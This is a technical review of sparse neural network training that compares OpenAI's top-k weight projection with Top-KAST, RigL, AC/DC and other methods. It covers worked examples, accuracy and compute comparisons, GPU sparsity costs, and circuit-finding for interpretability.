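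Now suppose training keeps a dense copy, uses only the larger entry in the forward pass, and applies both gradients to the copy. The second entry gains 0.2 per step. It draws level with the first at the fifth step and overtakes it at the sixth:

```
after step    dense copy       weights in use    loss
0             (1, 0)           (1, 0)            2
5             (1, 1)           (1, 0)            2
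6             (1, 1.2)         (0, 1.2)          0.82
11            (1.5, 1.53)      (0, 1.53)         0.61
12            (1.6, 1.57)      (1.6, 0)          2.18
13            (1.54, 1.77)     (0, 1.77)         0.53
...
in the end,   (3, 2.85)        (3, 0)            4
repeating     (2.8, 3.05)      (0, 3.05)         1.05
              (2.9, 2.95)      (0, 2.95)         0.95
```

The dense copy reaches the better support but does not stay there. While the second weight is in use, the first is absent from the forward pass, so its gradient remains −1 however large its stored value becomes. The stored value therefore grows past its ideal of 1 and overtakes the second weight at step 12. The two weights then keep swapping and end in a three-step cycle with an average loss of 2.0, no better than the loss at which projection got stuck.

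A smaller step size doesn't cure this. Suppose both stored values hover around a level m and the first weight is in use for a share p of the steps. The gains and losses of each stored value then balance when

```
first weight:     p·(m − 1) = 1 − p
second weight:    2p = (1 − p)·(m − 2)
```

The solution is m = 3 and p = 1/3 for any step size. But if the support were fixed after step 6, the second weight would settle at 2 and the loss at its minimum of 0.5. A dense copy is useful for finding a support, but the support has to be fixed at some point.

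### Dense copies in real networks

At every step, Top-KAST selects two sets of weights in each layer. Set A holds the k largest entries of the dense copy, and the forward pass uses only these. Set B contains A and the next-largest entries, and the backward pass computes gradients only for B. The remaining weights keep their stored values. If B covers the whole layer, Top-KAST without its extra penalty is the same as the procedure in the example above.

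Like Jin and colleagues, Jayakumar and colleagues worried that the weights chosen first would stay in use only because the others never grew large enough. They added a penalty that shrinks the stored values in A, which makes them easier to overtake. It shrinks the unused weights in B more strongly, by a factor of 1/D, where D is the fraction of weights in use. The stronger penalty is meant to stop weights of nearly equal size from "teetering" in and out of use.

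In the two-weight example, D is 1/2. A penalty of this form adds c·w to the gradient of the weight in use and 2c·w to that of the hidden one. The second weight then takes over and stays in use if c is above 1/3. The penalty also shrinks it, so that it settles at 1.43 instead of 2 when c is 0.4. The coefficient in the paper's ImageNet experiments was only 0.0001, though gradients in a real network are also far smaller than in the example.

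One of their experiments comes close to the control missing from OpenAI's ablations, a run in which the support stops changing. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 32,000 steps with 90% of weights at zero in the forward pass and gradients for all of them. In some runs they stopped updating the unused weights early:

| Unused weights get updates until step | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68.26 |
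| 5,000 | 72.05 |
| 16,000 | 74.14 |
| 32,000 | 74.65 |

Without any such updates, the network is limited almost entirely to the weights that were largest at random initialization, and it loses 6.4 percentage points. Allowing the updates during the first 5,000 steps recovers more than half of this loss, while allowing them during the second half of training adds only 0.5 points. In this network, changing which weights are nonzero helps mainly early in training.

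Jayakumar and colleagues also counted how many weights came into use, which Gao and colleagues did not. With 80% zeros in the forward pass and 50% in the backward pass, only about 5% of the weights that began in set C were ever used, most of them near the start. Set C was half the network, so these weights were 2.5% of the total. Since 20% of all weights were in use at any time, at most an eighth of the weights in use can have come from C. The count is low partly because a weight in C gets no gradient and can enter only if larger weights shrink. The count also leaves out the weights that started in B but outside A, which were much more likely to come into use.

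Choosing the extra weights in B at random gives every weight an occasional gradient. This raised accuracy from 73.03% to 74.76% with 90% zeros in the forward pass and 80% in the backward pass. But with 95% and 90% zeros, it lowered accuracy from 70.42% to 68.48%. In a very sparse network, random sampling takes too long to reach the few weights that matter. OpenAI's recipe avoids this problem because it computes a gradient for every weight at every step.

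Selecting the largest weights only once every 100 steps made almost no difference. Accuracy went from 75.03% to 75.14% with 80% zeros, from 73.03% to 73.18% with 90%, and from 70.42% to 70.38% with 95%. This is expected with a dense copy, since the stored values accumulate updates between selections either way. OpenAI might not get the same result by projecting every 100 steps, because a longer interval in its method would give zeroed weights far more time to grow.

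### A new start at zero, with time to grow

Every 100 steps, RigL removes some of the smallest nonzero weights, computes the gradient at all positions, and activates the same number of connections where the gradient is largest. The new weights start at zero and stay active until at least the next revision, so they never have to pass a threshold in one step. The share of connections replaced at each revision starts at 30% and falls along a cosine curve, and revisions stop about three quarters of the way through training.

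The protected period is the main difference from projection at every step. Under Adam with steady gradients, a new weight could move about 100 times the learning rate before the next revision, whereas a zeroed weight in OpenAI's recipe can move at most 1.165 times the learning rate before the projection resets it. Evci and colleagues tried starting new weights at random values or a small distance along the gradient, but neither improved results, so a weight can evidently start at zero if it has time to grow.

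Their 2020 study also tested whether training gets stuck when the set of nonzero weights is fixed. They searched for a path of low training loss between a ResNet-50 trained with a fixed random mask and a better solution found by pruning. Straight lines, and curves restricted to the sparse weights, all crossed a region of high loss, but the loss fell almost steadily along a curve through the full space of weights. When they continued training from the poor solution, RigL escaped from it and further training with the fixed mask did not, which fits the theory of fixed points.

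OpenAI's recipe judges zero weights by an average of their gradients rather than the latest one, because Adam's first moment covers zero positions too. An earlier method, SNFS by Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, also keeps momentum for every weight and opens connections where the momentum is largest. Evci and colleagues compared it with RigL, which uses the latest gradient, with the same division of nonzero weights between layers. SNFS reached 75.2% accuracy and RigL 75.1% with 80% zeros, and 72.9% and 73.0% with 90%. Averaging brought no measurable gain. However, each gradient was already an average over a batch of 4,096 images, and momentum could matter more with noisier gradients.

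SDNN and AC/DC let all weights grow together in dense phases. For SDNN, Jin and colleagues first train the dense network for 15 epochs. They then keep the largest weights in each layer and train only these for 150 epochs, or 40 on ImageNet. They release the zeroed weights, train everything for 15 epochs, and repeat the cycle. Early in training, a large proportion of the weights zeroed in one round became large in the next dense phase, but this proportion fell as training went on, as it did with Top-KAST.

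In Jin and colleagues' 2016 experiments on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a network with half its weights at zero had an error rate of 6.91%, compared with 8.81% for the dense original. With 90% of the weights at zero, the error rate was 9.09%. On ImageNet, AlexNet's top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses) fell from 19.56% to 17.90% with half the weights at zero and to 18.75% with three quarters at zero. Much of the improvement may come from the long training. The CIFAR-10 baseline is taken from the original paper on that network, and Jin and colleagues do not report results for a dense network trained for as many epochs as theirs.

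AC/DC, from 2021, has shorter phases and always ends with a sparse one. In the ImageNet runs, Peste and colleagues began with 10 dense epochs, then alternated between five sparse epochs and five dense ones. The last dense phase lasted 10 epochs and the final sparse phase 15. Peste and colleagues selected the largest weights across the whole network instead of within each layer.

The two-weight example shows how a dense phase differs from a dense copy. If training projects only every seven steps, at the same step size of 0.1, the second weight reaches 1.04 by the first projection and displaces the first weight. The first weight grows back to 0.52 in each later interval, but the second keeps moving towards 2, so the second is always the one kept. The weights do not keep swapping, because both take part in the forward pass while they grow, and their gradients shrink as they approach their ideal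 values. In a dense copy, a hidden weight's gradient does not depend on how far its stored value has grown.

Dense phases do not correct every mistake. With the second loss from that example, 4(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 2)², every long dense phase leads back to (1, 2). The projection then keeps the wrong weight again, because extra time to grow doesn't change which weight has the larger magnitude.

Dense phases also cannot revive every part of a network. Peste and colleagues found that a small percentage of weights stayed at zero even when every weight was trainable. They attribute this to filters, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, that the sparse phases had removed completely. These filters are equivalent to the dead neurons in OpenAI's models and receive no gradients even during a long dense phase.

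### Accuracy on the same tasks

Results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet allow a rough comparison. The figures are accuracies in percent for training runs of normal length, and the dense network reaches 76.8%. WoodFisher, which uses estimates of curvature to choose which weights to prune, represents methods that prune after training.

| Method | 80% zero | 90% zero | 95% zero | 98% zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
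| RigL | 74.6 | 72.0 | 67.5 | |
| Top-KAST | 75.0 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| AC/DC | 76.3 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 68.4 |
| WoodFisher | 76.8 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 65.6 |

Pruning a finished network is slightly better at 80% and 90% sparsity, and AC/DC is better at 95% and 98%. This is some evidence that giving zeroed weights repeated chances to return matters more as networks become sparser. But the methods also differ in other ways. Top-KAST leaves the first and last layers dense, and when Peste and colleagues did the same, AC/DC's accuracy rose to 74.2% at 95% sparsity and 71.3% at 98%. AC/DC and WoodFisher can also move nonzero weights between layers, unlike the RigL runs in the table.

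RigL benefits from longer training, which allows more revisions of its mask. With five times as many steps, it reached 76.6% accuracy with 80% zeros and 75.7% with 90%. Evci and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that extra training did little for networks with a fixed mask. The frequency of revisions mattered less than one might expect. Of the four intervals they tried, from 50 to 1,000 steps, 100 was best, but even 1,000 gave more than 73.5%.

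Language modelling is closer to OpenAI's case, and here the advantage of letting weights return is harder to see. Jayakumar and colleagues trained Transformer-XL, a transformer for long texts, to predict the enwik8 dataset character by character. The dense model with 277 million parameters reached 0.99 bits per character (lower is better), and Top-KAST reached 1.00 with 80% zeros. A dense model with 44 million parameters, roughly the same size as the sparse one, reached 1.06.

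They compared Top-KAST with ordinary gradual pruning on a smaller Transformer-XL, whose dense version reached 1.00:

| Share of zero weights | Gradual pruning | Top-KAST, gradients for all weights | Top-KAST, gradients for some |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 95% | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.17 |

Gradual pruning is slightly better throughout. Evci and colleagues similarly found that, in a recurrent network that predicted characters, RigL did better than the other methods that start sparse but not as well as pruning. So for language models with up to 95% zeros, gradually pruning a dense model seems to find a set of nonzero weights at least as good as the sets these methods find. This supports the possibility that L0 annealing accounts for most of the success of OpenAI's recipe.

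Peste and colleagues compared AC/DC with Top-KAST on WikiText-103, where models predict whole words. With 80% zeros, AC/DC had a perplexity of 20.65, while Top-KAST had 19.8 with gradients for all weights and 21.3 with gradients for 40% of them. With 90% zeros, AC/DC had 22.32, and Top-KAST had 25.1 with gradients for 20% of the weights. Each AC/DC result comes from a single run, and the dense baselines differ slightly, at 18.95 for AC/DC and 18.3 for Top-KAST. The two Top-KAST results at 80% give the cleanest comparison, and there restricting the gradients raised perplexity by 1.5 points. Gradients at zero positions are therefore useful in a transformer, at least when a dense copy of the weights accumulates them.

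### Running totals behind a threshold

Bregman-based training also accumulates updates, but it brings a weight back gently. Each weight w has a hidden total p. After every gradient step,

```
p ← p − η·g
w ← sign(p) · max(|p| − λ, 0)
```

A weight stays at zero until the size of its total exceeds λ, then starts near zero. In the two-weight example with λ = 1, a step size of 0.1 and totals of 2 and 0, the second weight's total passes λ at the sixth step, as in the dense copy. But the weight starts at 0.2 instead of 1.2, and the first weight stays in use. These two lines don't limit the number of nonzero weights, so training would continue to the dense solution (1, 2).

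Aloradi and colleagues' adaptive scheme limits the number of nonzero weights by adjusting λ. It raises λ if too few weights are zero and lowers it if too many are, typically every 50 steps. Networks start with very few nonzero weights and gain more, the reverse of L0 annealing. AdaBreg replaces the gradient step with an Adam step.

Their speaker-recognition networks matched dense ones when up to 95% of the weights were zero. At 99%, one of the two architectures nearly collapsed under AdaBreg because its final classification layer held most of the nonzero weights. Doubling λ for that layer largely fixed the problem. OpenAI's separate budget for each matrix prevents this kind of failure.

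In their experiments with 99% zeros, accuracy on held-out data sometimes fell sharply and then recovered. They suspect that changes in the support cut connections that certain speakers depended on, which would mean that exchanges can do harm when so few weights remain. In their pruning baseline with 90% zeros, validation accuracy was 7.5% when they pruned the network all at once at initialization, compared with 96.8% when they pruned it gradually over ten epochs. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that cutting most weights in the first few steps barely affected the final loss. A plausible reason is that weights can return in OpenAI's recipe but normally can't after pruning. However, the networks, tasks and optimizers also differ, and much of the damage in the speaker networks came from the classification layer.

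*Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (Lunk, Scott and Bungert, 2026) adds periods in which the support is frozen, alternating with periods in which Bregman updates can change it. The paper reports that test accuracy is maintained, which agrees with the evidence from Top-KAST and RigL that the support doesn't need to be able to change at every step.

### Large language models since 2025

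Most recent work on large language models starts from a trained dense model and aims for two zeros in every group of four weights, because current NVIDIA chips can process this pattern, called 2:4, faster. Only half the weights are zero, and the choice of which to keep compares each weight with only the three others in its group.

In *SparseForge*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) delay the final choice of which weights to remove. They multiply each weight by a mask value between 0 and 1 and continue training. At intervals, they score the weights by curvature times squared magnitude, then move the mask values of the two highest-scoring weights in each group towards 1 and the others towards 0. The mask values get closer to 0 or 1 over time, and a final projection sets them to exactly 0 or 1. The stored weights keep receiving updates during training because a straight-through estimator ignores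 the mask when passing gradients back. A weight with a low mask value therefore keeps its stored value, and its mask value can rise again if its score improves.

In *CAST* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues go further and use the dense weights in the forward pass throughout training. Their optimizer shrinks the weights outside the mask and chooses the mask again by magnitude every 10 steps. By the end, the weights outside the mask are so small that removing them does not harm the model.

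Liu and colleagues compared these methods on LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy is the average over seven tasks:

| Method | Retraining tokens | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | | 56.43 | 5.12 |
| SparseGPT, no retraining | | 47.16 | 10.42 |
| Naive retraining | 10 billion | 54.73 | 5.78 |
| SR-STE | 10 billion | 54.99 | 5.74 |
| CAST | 7.5 billion | 55.91 | 5.58 |
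| CAST | 40 billion | 57.52 | 5.21 |
| SparseForge | 5 billion | 57.27 | 6.09 |

SparseForge has higher accuracy than the dense model but worse perplexity than even naive retraining. Accuracy depends heavily on the retraining data. In a separate comparison, switching to a different text collection raised it by two points, about the same as the gap between SparseForge and the weaker methods. The table is therefore poor evidence that a soft mask finds a better set of weights to keep. A more controlled test replaced only the curvature score, using magnitude instead. Accuracy fell from 57.23% to 55.61%, and perplexity rose from 6.38 to 6.53. This agrees with the earlier finding that magnitude is an imperfect guide to which weights to remove.

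None of the baselines in this comparison reselects the largest weights after every update and stores the others as zeros. SR-STE is the closest, since its forward pass is sparse, but it keeps a dense copy of the weights. Aloradi and colleagues compare their optimizers with dense training and gradual pruning, not with hard projection at every step.

One 2026 experiment outside language modelling does include it. The Projected-AdamW variant in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* keeps three weights per row after every AdamW update, in networks that predict one step of Rule 30, a simple cellular automaton. It also rescales each row so that its squared length equals d, the number of inputs. If the three remaining weights are about equal, each has a magnitude of about √(d/3), or 5.8 for 100 inputs. Adam cannot move a weight that far from zero in one step at an ordinary learning rate, so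 a zeroed weight can return only after one of the three has shrunk almost to zero and the other two have grown to maintain the row's length. This rescaling makes it harder for zeroed weights to return than in OpenAI's recipe.

### Relevance to models with 99% zeros

Most of these researchers wanted networks that were smaller or needed less compute, so they worked at 50% to 95% zeros and judged success by accuracy. OpenAI's models have up to 99.9% zeros and are meant to be readable. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, each neuron has about 205 connections at 90% zeros and about two at 99.9%. Losing one connection for a few hundred steps is a minor disturbance to a neuron with 205 but may disable a neuron with two. Methods that exchange many weights at a time, as RigL does early in training, could therefore be much more disruptive at 99.9% zeros.

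AC/DC's lead over RigL on ImageNet grows with the share of zeros, but part of this trend comes from how the nonzero weights are divided between layers rather than from how zeroed weights return. The lead is 1.7 points at 80% zeros, 3.0 at 90% and 5.6 at 95%. When RigL uses a better division between layers, the lead shrinks to 1.2, 2.0 and 3.4 points. It would therefore be risky to extrapolate the trend and predict an enormous advantage at 99.9%.

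The starting point also matters. RigL starts with a random sparse network, and Top-KAST with the largest of its random initial weights, so both depend on later changes to find a good support. Top-KAST lost 6.4 points without updates to unused weights, and a network that first trained densely and then annealed would probably lose less. Gradual pruning's good results in language modelling are consistent with this.

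The finding most likely to carry over is that a weight benefits from time to grow before it is ranked against the others. This holds for RigL's protected periods and AC/DC's dense phases, and it also follows from the arithmetic of a single update. OpenAI's recipe already computes the gradients needed to give zeroed weights this time. After annealing, for example, the projection could exempt a small number of zero weights with the largest first moments for 100 steps and then rank them with the rest. Gao and colleagues believe their method explores possible sets of nonzero weights inefficiently, which gives some reason to expect that this change would lower the loss. It is unknown whether the circuits would also become smaller, because none of the studies that compared these methods examined circuits.

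## Measurements of compute and memory cost

OpenAI's recipe computes a gradient for every zeroed weight, which requires all the arithmetic of dense training. Gao and colleagues experimented with changes that would let them use sparse matrix software, but set them aside because many would have made their code harder to modify. Training a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand therefore takes at least as much compute as training a dense model of the same width.

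### Arithmetic in one training step

Take a matrix with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a typical size for the first matrix of an MLP block in a model with 2,048 channels. It has 16,777,216 entries, and a budget of one in a thousand keeps 16,777 of them. Each training step multiplies three pairs of matrices, where x holds the activations for all tokens in the batch and δ the errors:

```
forward pass       y = W·x           sparse × dense
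input gradient     ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ·δ      sparse × dense
weight gradient    G = δ·xᵀ          dense × dense
```

If the program treats W as dense, each product takes 16.8 million multiplications per token. A program that skips zero weights would need 16,777 each for the forward pass and the input gradient. The weight gradient would still take 16.8 million, because W does not appear in that product. The total would therefore fall from 50.3 million multiplications per token to 16.8 million, a factor of about three, which is the limit however sparse the model is.

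The projection then discards 999 of every 1,000 updated entries, but the program has to compute the weight gradient before it can tell which entries will survive. Gao and colleagues note that under plain gradient descent, a program could save memory by picking out the largest entries during the multiplication instead of storing all of G. With Adam, that is not enough, because every entry of G also has to go into the moments.

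### Memory for weights and moments

With four bytes for each number and four for each stored position, the matrix takes up this much memory:

| | All entries | Nonzero entries only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 67.1 MB | 0.134 MB, including positions |
| Gradient | 67.1 MB | 0.067 MB |
| First moment | 67.1 MB | 0.067 MB |
| Second moment | 67.1 MB | 0.067 MB |
| Total | 268.4 MB | 0.336 MB |

Storing only the nonzero weights saves just a quarter of the total memory. The optimizer's moments still take 134 MB, a thousand times as much as the sparse weights. For OpenAI's largest models, with 1.9 billion parameters, the same four arrays need about 30 GB, half of it for the moments. That fits on one 80 GB NVIDIA H100 GPU, but a model ten times larger would not.

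Storing moments for only some entries made training worse, so Gao and colleagues suggest combining that approach with Adafactor, an optimizer that replaces the table of second moments with one average per row and one per column. For this matrix, Adafactor would store 10,240 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They do not report trying the combination.

### The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. They give no timings or derivation, so this is an expert estimate rather than a measurement. The comparison is with a much smaller dense model, not one of the same width.

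A simple estimate gives the same range. Suppose a nonzero weight in a sparse model contributes as much to performance as a weight in a dense model. A sparse model with one weight in a thousand nonzero then matches a dense model a thousandth of its size, but with dense arithmetic it uses a thousand times as much compute per token. With one weight in a hundred nonzero, the ratio is 100. The true ratio could be lower, because training also selects which weights are nonzero, or higher, because dead neurons waste part of the sparse model.

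### Scattered zeros on a GPU

GPUs are poor at saving computation by skipping zeros, because most of their speed comes from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second for an H100's tensor cores, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. To keep the tensor cores busy, a program copies rectangular tiles of each matrix into fast on-chip memory and reuses each number many times.

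Top-k projection scatters the nonzero weights too widely for the program to skip empty tiles. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a tile of 128 × 128 entries contains about 16 nonzero weights. If their positions are random, the chance that a tile is empty is less than one in ten million, so the program cannot skip any of the 1,024 tiles in the example matrix. It could drop the rows and columns of completely dead neurons, which would help if there are many of them.

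The ordinary cores do not need tiles and can process nonzero weights one at a time. They can perform 60 trillion operations per second and the tensor cores 989 trillion, so at full speed the two would take the same time when about 6% of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that the ordinary cores are faster only below 1%. Fetching scattered numbers from memory probably explains much of the gap.

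This crossover also limits how much sparse software can reduce the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times. If the two methods take equally long when 1% of the weights are nonzero, each nonzero weight takes as long on the ordinary cores as 100 weights on the tensor cores. With one weight in a thousand nonzero, a sparse forward pass would therefore be ten times faster than a dense one, but about 100 times slower than a forward pass through a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights.

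Gao and colleagues argue that even special hardware could not completely close the gap with dense training. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can send any number to any arithmetic unit, and this wiring takes up space that a chip for dense weights can use for arithmetic. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining gap would be.

### The 2:4 pattern

Tensor cores can skip some zeros when weights follow the 2:4 pattern, which allows at most two nonzero values in each group of four. Nearly every group in OpenAI's sparsest models already meets this condition. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the positions are random, about four groups in a billion have three or more nonzero weights.

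The hardware always processes two values per group, even if both are zero. If one weight in a thousand were nonzero, 499 of every 500 multiplications it performs would be by zero. The speedup can't exceed a factor of two, and Gao and colleagues generally measured smaller speedups. They saw the most benefit when 1% to 50% of weights were nonzero.

*Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the groups of four must lie along the dimension that the multiplication sums over, and that the backward pass computes the input gradient with the transposed matrix, whose groups run the other way. Training therefore has to compress the weights in both directions whenever they change. Gao and colleagues would like to do both compressions during the top-k operation, to avoid reading the matrix again.

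The speed of 2:4 multiplication also depends on matrix size. In tests on an H100, *SlideSparse* (2026) found that it was slower than dense multiplication for dimensions below 512 and 1.79 times as fast at 16,384. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times for the linear layers of language models that already used 8-bit numbers. These results are for inference, where the program compresses the weights once in advance. Qin also reports that two widely used open-source packages, vLLM and LLM Compressor, removed 2:4 support in 2026 because few people used it.

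### Finding the threshold without sorting

The projection itself also takes time. PyTorch's standard top-k operation uses a form of sorting, which does more work than necessary, since the projection needs only the threshold and not the order of the weights. Gao and colleagues found it much faster to search for the threshold by bisection:

```
low ← 0;  high ← largest magnitude in U
repeat:
    mid ← (low + high) / 2
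    count the entries with magnitude at least mid
    if the count is k: stop and keep those entries
    if it is above k:  low ← mid
    if it is below k:  high ← mid
```

In the nine-entry example with k = 3, the largest magnitude after the update was 0.47. The search tests thresholds of 0.235, 0.1175 and 0.0588, which each leave two entries, and then 0.0294, which leaves the required three. Each round reads the matrix but writes almost nothing. A real program also needs a rule for ties.

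The speedup was largest for activations, to which OpenAI's models also apply top-k. Each token's activations form a short row that fits in fast memory, so the GPU can process many rows in parallel. The GPU has to read a 67 MB weight matrix from slower memory in every round, but the program projects weights only once per step, regardless of the number of tokens.

Approximate top-k can be even faster because it can select the largest entries from separate buckets in parallel. In OpenAI's early experiments, buckets that lined up with matrix rows made training worse. In the example matrix, such buckets would give each of the 8,192 neurons about two incoming connections, regardless of how many it needed. Buckets that mix entries from many rows should avoid this problem. Faster selection does not reduce the computation needed for the weight gradient, however.

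### Choosing the support less often

To reduce the computation for the weight gradient, Gao and colleagues propose approximating the top-k selection or spreading it over many steps, much as RigL regrows weights periodically. Between selections, the set of nonzero positions stays fixed, so the program needs the gradient at only those 16,777 positions instead of all 16.8 million.

The table gives estimated savings for a model with one weight in a thousand nonzero, using the time for one dense product as the unit. The estimates assume that sparse products take as long as dense ones when 1% of the weights are nonzero, and that computing the gradient only for the nonzero weights is as efficient as the other sparse products. They exclude the optimizer and the projection.

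| Method | Forward | Input gradient | Weight gradient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2:4 weights at the maximum speedup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sparse products on ordinary cores | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| The same, with a full weight gradient every 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

A tenfold saving would require changing the training method. A zeroed weight could return only once every 100 steps instead of at every step, and the selection would have no recent moments for that weight. Since Adam's averages cover roughly the last 10 to 20 gradients, computing full gradients for the last 20 steps before each selection would largely restore them. Compute would then be 0.28 for the weight gradient and 0.48 for the whole step, still about a sixth of dense training. Top-KAST lost almost no accuracy when it selected weights this rarely, but it keeps a dense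 copy of the weights.

Computing only chosen entries of a matrix product is hard to do efficiently on hardware. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) tested this operation on a specialized AI chip, which was generally at least ten times as fast as an ordinary processor but spent much of its time copying data. The result is a poor guide to training because the matrices in the test shared a dimension of only 2, while the shared dimension in a weight gradient is the number of tokens in the batch.

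### The dense phase at the start

L0 annealing limits all these savings because the model is dense for much of training. With a linear schedule over the first half of training and a target of one nonzero weight in a thousand, more than 1% of the weights are nonzero until annealing is 99.1% complete. Dense products are therefore faster for the first 49.5% of training. Even if the rest of training took no time, total training time would fall only by half. The tenfold saving per step in the last row of the table would reduce it by about 45%.

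If the number of nonzero weights instead fell exponentially, it would reach 1% after a third of training, and the saving would rise to about 60%. Cutting most weights in the first few steps, which barely affected the final loss, would save more. Gao and colleagues say that long annealing would take a massive amount of compute at larger scale. The hardware also needs enough memory to hold the dense model at the start, even if sparse storage would shrink it later.

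### Sparse software in 2026

Software for sparse matrices improved in 2026, though mostly for models with far fewer zeros than OpenAI's. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say their method is the first to beat dense multiplication on modern GPUs with high-bandwidth memory when about half the weights are zero and the zeros follow no pattern. It packs most of the nonzero weights into the 2:4 pattern, moves surplus ones into empty slots, and separately handles the few that remain. The program arranges the weights before inference, and in top-k training it would have to do so again whenever the set of nonzero weights changed.

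Developers aim for moderate sparsity because heavier pruning damages a finished language model. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) treats 30% to 50% zeros as the practical range. Developers therefore have less commercial reason to write fast software for 99.9% zeros.

Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026) come closest to the sparsity of OpenAI's models in *Beyond Masked Sparsity*. Their software, SNACK, stores only nonzero weights and computes the weight gradient only at those positions. They skip the gradient for the other weights because a mask keeps those weights frozen anyway. OpenAI's recipe does not freeze them, so SNACK would need a separate rule for bringing zeroed weights back.

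They trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on a consumer GPU. Only the MLP weights were sparse:

| Method | MLP weights at zero | Training latency (ms) | Peak memory (MB) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 39.9 | 2,032 | 29.7 |
| Dense arithmetic with a mask | 99% | 41.8 | 2,261 | 131.9 |
| SNACK | 90% | 127.2 | 1,498 | 77.3 |
| SNACK | 95% | 86.1 | 1,421 | 103.2 |
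| SNACK | 99% | 70.7 | 1,366 | 130.3 |

At 99% zeros, SNACK uses a third less memory than the dense model but takes nearly twice as long. More zeros would probably not make it faster than dense training on this GPU. Extrapolating linearly from the results at 95% and 99% zeros to 100% gives about 67 milliseconds, so most of the remaining time is overhead or goes to the dense parts of the model.

The paper's large speedups are for single layers and very small batches. With 90% zeros and a batch of one, a layer of 12,500 × 10,000 weights took 163 microseconds, compared with 619 microseconds for a dense layer. With a batch of four, a layer of 10,000 × 10,000 weights took 484 microseconds, compared with 497 for a dense layer. At 99% zeros, the 10,000 × 10,000 layer took 64 microseconds. However, language models train on thousands of tokens at once, which favours dense multiplication.

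Sparse activations have sped up training in practice. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, kept the weights dense and added a penalty that made more than 99% of the MLP activations zero. On H100 GPUs, a model with two billion parameters trained 21.9% faster and ran 20.5% faster, with almost no loss of accuracy. A model with half a billion parameters ran 17.0% faster but trained 1.5% slower.

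Activation sparsity reduces the compute needed for the weight gradient, which weight sparsity cannot do. The gradient is the product δ·xᵀ, where x is the vector of activations. Because the zeros in x are known before the multiplication starts, the program can skip them.

In OpenAI's models, about a quarter of the activations x and a quarter of the errors δ are nonzero. If their zeros are independent, about one in sixteen terms of the weight gradient is nonzero. An H100's ordinary cores are about sixteen times slower than its tensor cores, so computing only the nonzero terms on ordinary cores would at best be as fast as computing every term on tensor cores. Keeping fewer activations would leave fewer terms to compute, but Gao and colleagues found that too much activation sparsity worsens the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

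## Inspection of the trained models

Sparse models need far more compute than dense ones of similar capability, so their value depends on how much easier they are to understand. Gao and colleagues tested this with 20 small Python tasks, in each of which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one task, it must close a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, the code defines a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose whether `.add` or `+=` follows the variable's name. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the detail that decides the answer, such as the opening quote.

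### Finding a circuit

Gao and colleagues treat a model as a graph whose nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a switch and train the switches while the model's weights stay fixed. A node that is off outputs its average activation over the training data, whatever the input, which researchers call mean ablation. The search minimizes

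```
task loss + c · (number of nodes that are on)
```

A switch jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, so the backward pass substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The search then keeps just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A last step rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores, and Gao and colleagues aren't sure this is justified in general. They ran 256 searches for each model and task to tune the settings.

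At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model, averaged over the tasks. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit's nodes. Performance on the task fell severely, so the model depends on those nodes.

Part of the 16-fold difference arises because the main measure of circuit size is the number of edges. Suppose a circuit contains ten residual channels and ten neurons that can read from them. In a dense model this makes 100 edges, whether or not the task needs them all. In a sparse model, most of these pairs aren't connected, so they aren't counted. Fewer edges do make a circuit easier to read, but the ratio doesn't show that the sparse model uses 16 times fewer components.

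### Fewer weights or more width

Lowering L0 in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but raises its pretraining loss. Widening the model while holding L0 fixed makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. Doubling the width quadruples the number of positions in each matrix, so training can place each nonzero weight in four times as many positions, and each neuron has on average half as many connections. The benefit depends on training finding good positions among the new ones. L0 annealing could find them just by eliminating weights, so the result isn't evidence that zeroed weights become nonzero again.

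Gao and colleagues say that scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable is still an unsolved problem.

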